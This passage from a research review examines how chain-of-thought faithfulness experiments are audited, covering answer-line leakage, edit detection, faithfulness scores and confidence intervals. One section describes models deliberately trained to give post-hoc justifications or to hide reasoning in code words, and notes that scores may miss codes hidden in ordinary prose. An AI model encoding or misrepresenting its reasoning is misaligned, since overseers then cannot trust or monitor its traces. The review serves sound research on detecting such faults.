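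The paper's control suggests this ability is modest. On 18 problems where Qwen2.5-3B produced both right and wrong traces, their average scores differed by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this gives an AUROC of about 0.65. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the difference was only 0.13, or an AUROC of about 0.54. In the one reasoning model, wrong traces had slightly lower error scores than right ones, though with 14 problems this could be chance. Much of the signal may therefore reflect the problem's difficulty.

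The prompted corrections failed for another reason, since even with perfect knowledge of which answers were wrong, the smaller model corrected only about one in 40. Theron's models did far better, but he used problems that they could sometimes solve, and he placed the doubt directly after the faulty step. Telling a model that its answer is wrong may not help much if the model can't find the error or solve the problem another way.

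Steering and patching come closest to changing uncertainty itself, but neither experiment shows that uncertainty changed. Yuan and colleagues don't report whether steering changed stated confidence, answer entropy or the amount of checking. A direction may also predict errors without affecting how the model handles them.

Patching replaced far more than an error signal, because the hidden states came from a different text and also carried its content. A collapse to zero shows that mixing in those states damaged the model, which would happen whether or not the error signal has any influence. When the researchers subtracted only the error direction in the same experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 33% to 47%. Those percentages fit a rise from 5 to 7 out of 15 problems, which is too small a sample to establish or rule out a benefit.

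## Checking that a manipulation tests what it claims to test

Like patching, simpler edits to a trace can change more than the experimenter intended. An audit is a set of extra tests of whether an experiment supports its conclusion. It should establish four things:

- The edit changed the intended property, such as whether a step is correct.
- Other properties that could affect the answer, such as length, tone and format, stayed the same.
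- The trace had something to contribute on these questions.
- The measure responds to an effect that really exists.

A faulty edit can make a model seem to rely on its written reasoning less or more than it does. If an edit meant to plant a mistake leaves the step correct, the model will seem to ignore mistakes. If an edit breaks the format as well as changing the step, the model may seem to depend on a step it never used.

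### Confirming the edit

Researchers need little more than a reader and a sample of edits to check whether an edit worked. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted omissions, contradictions and invented details in models' explanations of moral judgements to see whether people would notice. Two annotators found the intended error in 95.8% of the explanations and an unintended one in 3.3%, and rated 97.5% as still coherent.

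*FaithformBench* (2026), which tests how faithfully models translate mathematical reasoning into formal language, used a panel of three language models to judge its edits. The panel rejected 2.2% of them, and was usually stricter than the human when the two disagreed. Removing the rejected edits changed no score by more than 0.01. This check is more useful than the rejection rate alone because it shows how much the bad edits affected the result. The judges need checking too, since Jia and Mu's labels depended heavily on the wording of the judge's prompt.

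Even labels made by people can mislead. Angdembay and colleagues compared their benchmark's label codes with the stored answers and found that the documentation had swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. The maintainers later corrected it, but anyone who had relied on the original version would have reported the results for right answers as those for wrong ones.

### The line that states the answer

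Garcia found that a single sentence at the end of a trace can produce most of an experiment's result. He divided worked solutions to GSM8K problems into thirds and corrupted one third at a time, for example by adding 1 to each number or swapping a plus for a minus. Qwen 2.5-3B then read the solution and gave an answer. He repeated the test after removing the sentence that states the final answer:

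| Corrupted part | Accuracy with the answer line | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% |
| First third | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third | 97% | 90% |
| Last third | 21% | 92% |

The solutions end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third can turn this into "The answer is 25", and the model can then copy the 25. Corruption of the last third lowers accuracy by 76 points with that sentence included but by only 4 points without it, slightly less than corruption of the middle third. The 76-point drop therefore doesn't show that the final steps are essential. The paper gives this drop for both 100 and 300 problems, so its sample size is unclear, but the difference between the two conditions is far too large for this to matter.

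Garcia also wrote 60 artificial problems whose solutions define the important quantities at the start and never state the answer. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, solved 80% of them with an intact solution, 3% with the first third corrupted and 70% with the last third corrupted. On GSM8K, the same model lost the most accuracy when he corrupted the last third. The two sets suggest opposite conclusions about which part of a trace matters. The sets differ in other ways too, so removing the answer line from the same problems is the stronger test.

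Removing the answer line can also cause problems. In one version, Garcia replaced it with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen 2.5-7B then gave 94 of 100 answers with the wrong sign. A more neutral replacement gave 27% accuracy, compared with 61% with the original line. With this replacement, corrupting the last third raised accuracy by 12 points, probably because the corruption also altered the replacement sentence. For this model, Garcia therefore relies on the 76 of 300 problems that it solved with both endings. Corrupting the last third led to wrong answers on 97% of these with the answer line and 11% without it. This supports his explanation, but only for problems on which the replacement did no harm.

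### Correct reasoning with a wrong ending

Garcia's experiment with correct steps and a wrong last line, described earlier for two Qwen models, measures copying more directly. It also included larger and smaller models from other families:

| Model | Gave the wrong answer | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 63% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73% | 27% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 30% | 39% |
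| Qwen3-14B | 48% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 1% | 94% |

The effect weakens in larger models and almost disappears at 32 billion parameters. The rates depend on the wording and the scoring. With a strongly worded ending, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer in every case if Garcia ignored minus signs, but in only 30% if he counted them. It never gave the right answer under either scoring method. With the milder ending that Garcia used for the 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong answer 59% of the time.

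Models of the same size can also differ. With the strong ending, Qwen3-14B followed the wrong answer 48% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the older Qwen 2.5-14B. The position of the wrong answer matters too. When Garcia moved it to a heading above the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it only 2% of the time.

He also combined correct and corrupted reasoning with correct and wrong final lines. These are the accuracies for Qwen 2.5-3B:

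| | Correct final line | Wrong final line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

Garcia concludes that the final line matters far more than the reasoning. The final line does have the larger effect, but correct reasoning still raises accuracy from 2% to 40% when the final line is wrong. When the final line is correct, accuracy is at least 95% whatever the reasoning, so the reasoning has hardly any room to help.

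### Garcia's three checks

Garcia recommends three checks for any experiment that corrupts traces. The first is a question-only control, which tests whether the model does significantly better with the trace than without it. The second is a description of the trace format, including where the traces state the answer. The third is to corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, because corrupting only one position can't distinguish reliance on a calculation from copying a stated answer.

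Qwen 2.5-3B passed the question-only control on GSM8K, scoring 97% with the solution and 6% without it. On the artificial problems it scored 18% with the solution and 8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18). Garcia treats results as uninterpretable when this control fails. That rule is right when corrupting the trace leaves the answer unchanged, since the model may have worked from the question alone. But if corrupting the trace changes the answer, the trace influenced the answer even if the model didn't need it.

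The description of the format should cover the whole trace. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* reports that models often state the answer early as well as at the end, and removing only the last line of such a trace would leave the answer in place.

### Whether models notice edits

In June 2026, Napa and colleagues tested deletions, insertions, replaced traces and the paraphrases discussed earlier to learn whether models might react to the tampering itself. The models either judged a finished trace or continued from an altered first half and then reported whether they had noticed anything.

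Even when the models were warned that someone might have changed the trace, their accuracy at detecting changes was generally only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. On science and general-knowledge questions, most results were not clearly above chance even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the trace. Replacing the whole trace with another model's was also hard to detect. Without a warning, the models did not comment on such changes. They were about as good at detecting edits to other models' traces as to their own, which suggests that they detect oddities in the text rather than recognise their own style.

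The models did best at spotting an irrelevant sentence about the Amazon rainforest. Accuracy fell well below 50% when the researchers inserted a sentence that was related to the problem but did not follow from the reasoning. Guessing would have scored higher, so some replies may have counted as errors because they lacked a verdict in the required format. Among the successes, Kimi K2.5 noticed that a trace had moved from option G to option I without discussing H.

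These results make open suspicion an unlikely explanation for most effects of editing in these models, but they don't rule it out in a minority of cases. A model that flags one altered trace in five and never flags an unaltered one is 60% accurate, and those flagged traces could account for much of a small effect. The samples were also fairly small. With the 30 AIME problems, the margin of error around 50% is about 18 points.

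The study measures only what models report, and a model can correct a planted error without identifying the text as altered. Napa and colleagues also could not test the leading commercial models, which they expect to detect alterations best, because the providers don't let users insert a trace.

### Models with known faults

Researchers can test whether a measure works by applying it to a model in which they have deliberately planted a fault. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues did this with OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. Its tasks were to make a string of zeros and ones alternate, calculate dates and find the largest island on a grid. A trace can greatly improve performance on such problems: a different model, Qwen3-4B, solved fewer than 20% of them without a trace and more than 90% with one.

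They trained one healthy version on ordinary traces and three faulty ones:

- The post-hoc version received the answer in the prompt and learned to write a justification for it.
- The encoded version learned to write in code words. In the island task, for instance, "minnow" stood for 1 and "reef" for island.
- The internalised version learned to write reasoning about an unrelated task and then answer the original question.

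Three scores compare the probability of the model's answer after its own trace with the probability after a change. Necessity removes the trace, paraphrasability rewords it, and substantivity replaces it with an irrelevant trace of the same length. Liu and colleagues expected these patterns:

| Version | No trace | Paraphrase | Irrelevant trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Answer less likely | Little change | Answer less likely |
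| Encoded | Answer less likely | Answer less likely | Answer less likely |
| Internalised | Answer less likely | Little change | Little change |
| Post-hoc | Little change | No prediction | No prediction |

On all three tasks, necessity distinguished the post-hoc version from the healthy one, as paraphrasability did for the encoded version and substantivity for the internalised version. The other expected patterns were less consistent. The paraphrase signal was strongest early in training. It was also small, averaging between −0.02 and −0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, depending on the paraphrasing model and its settings.

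The necessity result comes partly from the test's design, because the researchers left the correct answer in the prompt when they removed the post-hoc version's trace. Almost any model could then answer without reasoning, whether or not training had made its traces irrelevant. A better test would remove the answer from the prompt and check whether the trained model still answered without relying on its trace.

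The code was also easy to see, and a score that detects fish names in place of numbers might miss a code hidden in ordinary prose. The experiment therefore shows that the scores can detect crude faults, which is a useful minimum, but it doesn't show that a trace with a normal score is healthy. Liu and colleagues make a similar point, and add that removing or replacing a trace may disrupt some models more than others because of how they were trained.

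### The necessity score near certainty

The necessity score uses logarithms of the two probabilities:

$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{\log p_{\text{trace}} - \log p_{\text{none}}}{-\left(\log p_{\text{trace}} + \log p_{\text{none}}\right)}$$

A score near 1 should mean that the model needs the trace, and a score near 0 should mean that it doesn't. The following calculations are not from Liu and colleagues' paper. If the probability of the answer falls from 0.90 with the trace to 0.10 without it, the natural logarithms are −0.105 and −2.303, and the score is 2.197/2.408, or about 0.91. If the probability falls only from 0.99 to 0.97, the logarithms are −0.0101 and −0.0305, and the score is still about 0.50.

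| Probability with the trace | Probability without it | Fall | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 80 points | 0.91 |
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 37.5 points | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 2 points | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 20 points | 0.31 |

The score depends only on the ratio of the two logarithms. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.97 roughly triples the logarithm, and so does a fall from 0.50 to 0.125. A fall of 2 percentage points near certainty can even get a higher score than a fall of 20 points elsewhere. On easy questions, where a model is almost certain with or without a trace, the score can greatly exaggerate the trace's importance. Reporting the two probabilities next to the score would make such cases obvious.

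### Scores that measure something else

A score can respond reliably to an edit and still not measure what its name suggests. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested faithfulness scores by changing what a model took to be true, mainly through the prompt. For example, two versions of a model might both deny that Rihanna is a singer, one because it takes her to be a researcher and the other a lawyer. For the first version, a faithfulness score should be higher for the explanation that mentions a researcher. Ranking the two explanations at random would be right half the time.

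On fact-checking questions, filler replacement identified the right explanation 82% of the time for Qwen 2.5-7B but only 28% of the time for Gemma 2 9B. The corresponding figures for early answering were 75% and 42%. Paraphrasing was the most consistent method. It did significantly better than chance in five of eight combinations of model and task, though it never exceeded 61%. No method did significantly better than chance on questions that needed several facts.

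These results understate the methods somewhat. Ties counted as failures, which penalised versions that recorded only whether the answer changed. With Qwen on the fact-checking questions, early answering succeeded 3% of the time in that form and 75% of the time when it used probabilities. On the analogy questions, the attempt to change the model's beliefs often seems to have failed. The main tests also used ready-made explanations, so the results may not generalise well to the long traces of reasoning models.

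Angdembay and colleagues tested a score that removes one step of a trace at a time and counts the trace as more faithful if the answer's probability changes more. On average, traces that people had labelled unfaithful scored higher than those they had labelled faithful. The score's AUROC for detecting unfaithful traces was 0.349, well below chance. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while removing a step more easily disrupts a justification for an answer the model could not reach itself. The score may therefore be a reasonable measure of whether the answer depends on the trace, but not of whether the trace is faithful.

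Experimenters can avoid some of this ambiguity by calculating exactly what an edit should do. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), a model first writes an intermediate structure from which a program can compute the implied decision. Write m for the model's structure, m* for the edited one, y and y* for the decisions that the model gives with each, and C for the program's calculation. The model passes only if

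$$C(m) = y \quad \text{and} \quad C(m^*) = y^*$$

The first condition is not enough on its own, because the model could reach the right decision directly from the question. The second condition therefore requires the decision to follow the edit. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) instead introduces a known influence by giving the model an answer and telling it that an expert considers the answer correct. It then checks whether the scores respond to this hidden help.

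### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model needs the text between its intermediate results (the numbers here are invented). The model writes a trace for each of 200 mathematics problems, and a second model condenses each trace into a few lines. The first model answers each problem twice, once after the full trace and once after the summary. It gets 170 answers right with the traces (85%) and 169 with the summaries (84.5%). The team reports no loss of accuracy and concludes that most of the text was unnecessary.

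An auditor starts with the question-only control, where the trace is empty and the model gets 120 answers right, or 60%. The traces therefore add 25 points, and the auditor should compare any loss with that gain rather than with the full 85%.

The auditor next checks for answer leakage, such as a summary of the pencil problem that ends "so 13 each". They search the summaries with the methods of *Reasoning that Travels* and check a sample by hand. That study hand-checked 50 examples from each dataset where a language model did the searching. In the auditor's case, the search finds the answer in 150 of the 200 summaries.

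The auditor removes every statement of the answer from both the summaries and the traces, because removing it only from the summaries would give the traces an unfair advantage. Garcia had trouble with replacement sentences, so the auditor has reason to test the removal too, by deleting sentences of similar length that contain neither the answer nor a needed result. If that also lowers accuracy, the deletion itself is doing harm. Changing "13 each" to "14 each" in some of the original summaries would show directly how often the model copies from them.

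The summaries also have to keep the reasoning without improving it. A language model rates 180 of them as equivalent to their traces, but a program that compares the calculations accepts only 150. Wang and Reid's two checks disagreed similarly, and their results depended on which check they used. The auditor therefore reports the result for all 200 problems first, and then for each approved set. If the program mainly rejects summaries of hard problems, the loss may be smaller among the rest only because those problems are easier. People should also review some accepted and rejected summaries without knowing which led to right answers.

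A single answer per version would depend too much on chance, so the auditor collects four traces for each problem, has the second model summarise each one, and samples five answers after each version. With 200 problems, that gives 4,000 answers per version. For the empty trace, the auditor samples 20 answers per problem.

| Text before the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Trace without its answer | 82% |
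| Summary without its answer | 75% |
| Summary without its answer and half its intermediate results | 66% |

The last row tests whether the experiment can detect a loss. Removing needed results should lower accuracy, and it does, by 9 points. If accuracy had not fallen, an unchanged score for ordinary summaries would have meant little.

The summaries now do 7 points worse than the traces. To calculate the uncertainty, the auditor has to group the answers by question, because 20 answers to one problem are not 20 independent tests. The auditor averages the difference between the two versions for each problem, then measures how much these 200 averages vary. If their standard deviation is 0.30, the margin of error is

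$$1.96 \times \frac{0.30}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.042$$

The loss is therefore 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 11. Treating all 4,000 answers per version as independent would give a margin of only 1.8 points. Grouping doesn't always matter this much. When Angdembay and colleagues grouped their traces by question, one confidence interval widened only from 0.633–0.721 to 0.633–0.726. They had about four traces per question, each from a different model.

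Once the answers are removed, the traces add 22 points, and the summaries keep 15 of them. The 7-point loss may come from missing reasoning, from the shorter text or from wording the model would not have used itself. Length-matched filler would help test the effect of length, and summaries sampled from the model itself would help test the effect of wording. If the model can write more reasoning after the summary, the auditor also needs a comparison in which the model starts over with the same total number of tokens.

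The team's original data would not have established "no loss" even without any leakage. Suppose that 21 problems came out right only with the trace and 20 only with the summary. The difference is half a point, but its margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{21 + 20}}{200} \approx 0.063$$

The result is consistent with anything from a 6.8-point loss to a 5.8-point gain, and a 6.8-point loss would be more than a quarter of what the traces contribute. When a result is not statistically significant, the true difference may be zero, or the experiment may be too small to detect a real one.

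To claim there is no meaningful loss, the team should state in advance the largest loss it would consider unimportant. If it chooses 2 points, the whole confidence interval has to lie above −2. Even with an observed difference of zero, this would take about 1,970 problems with one answer per version, given the same rate of disagreement, or about 860 with the repeated samples and their standard deviation of 0.30. The right margin depends on the use. A developer who wants cheaper answers might accept a loss of 2 points, but that margin would be too wide to support a claim that the deleted text has no effect.

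*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* has a better-supported null result. When the researchers replaced a step they had classed as confabulated with text from another trace, accuracy fell by 0.2 points (p = 0.78), which implies a margin of error of between 1 and 2 points. The same replacement at nearby or randomly chosen steps lowered accuracy by about 2 points, so the test could detect a small effect. But on one set of logic problems, replacing the steps classed as confabulated lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. An average within the margin can therefore hide a substantial loss on some tasks, so a team that wants to claim no loss on any task has to apply its margin to each task separately.
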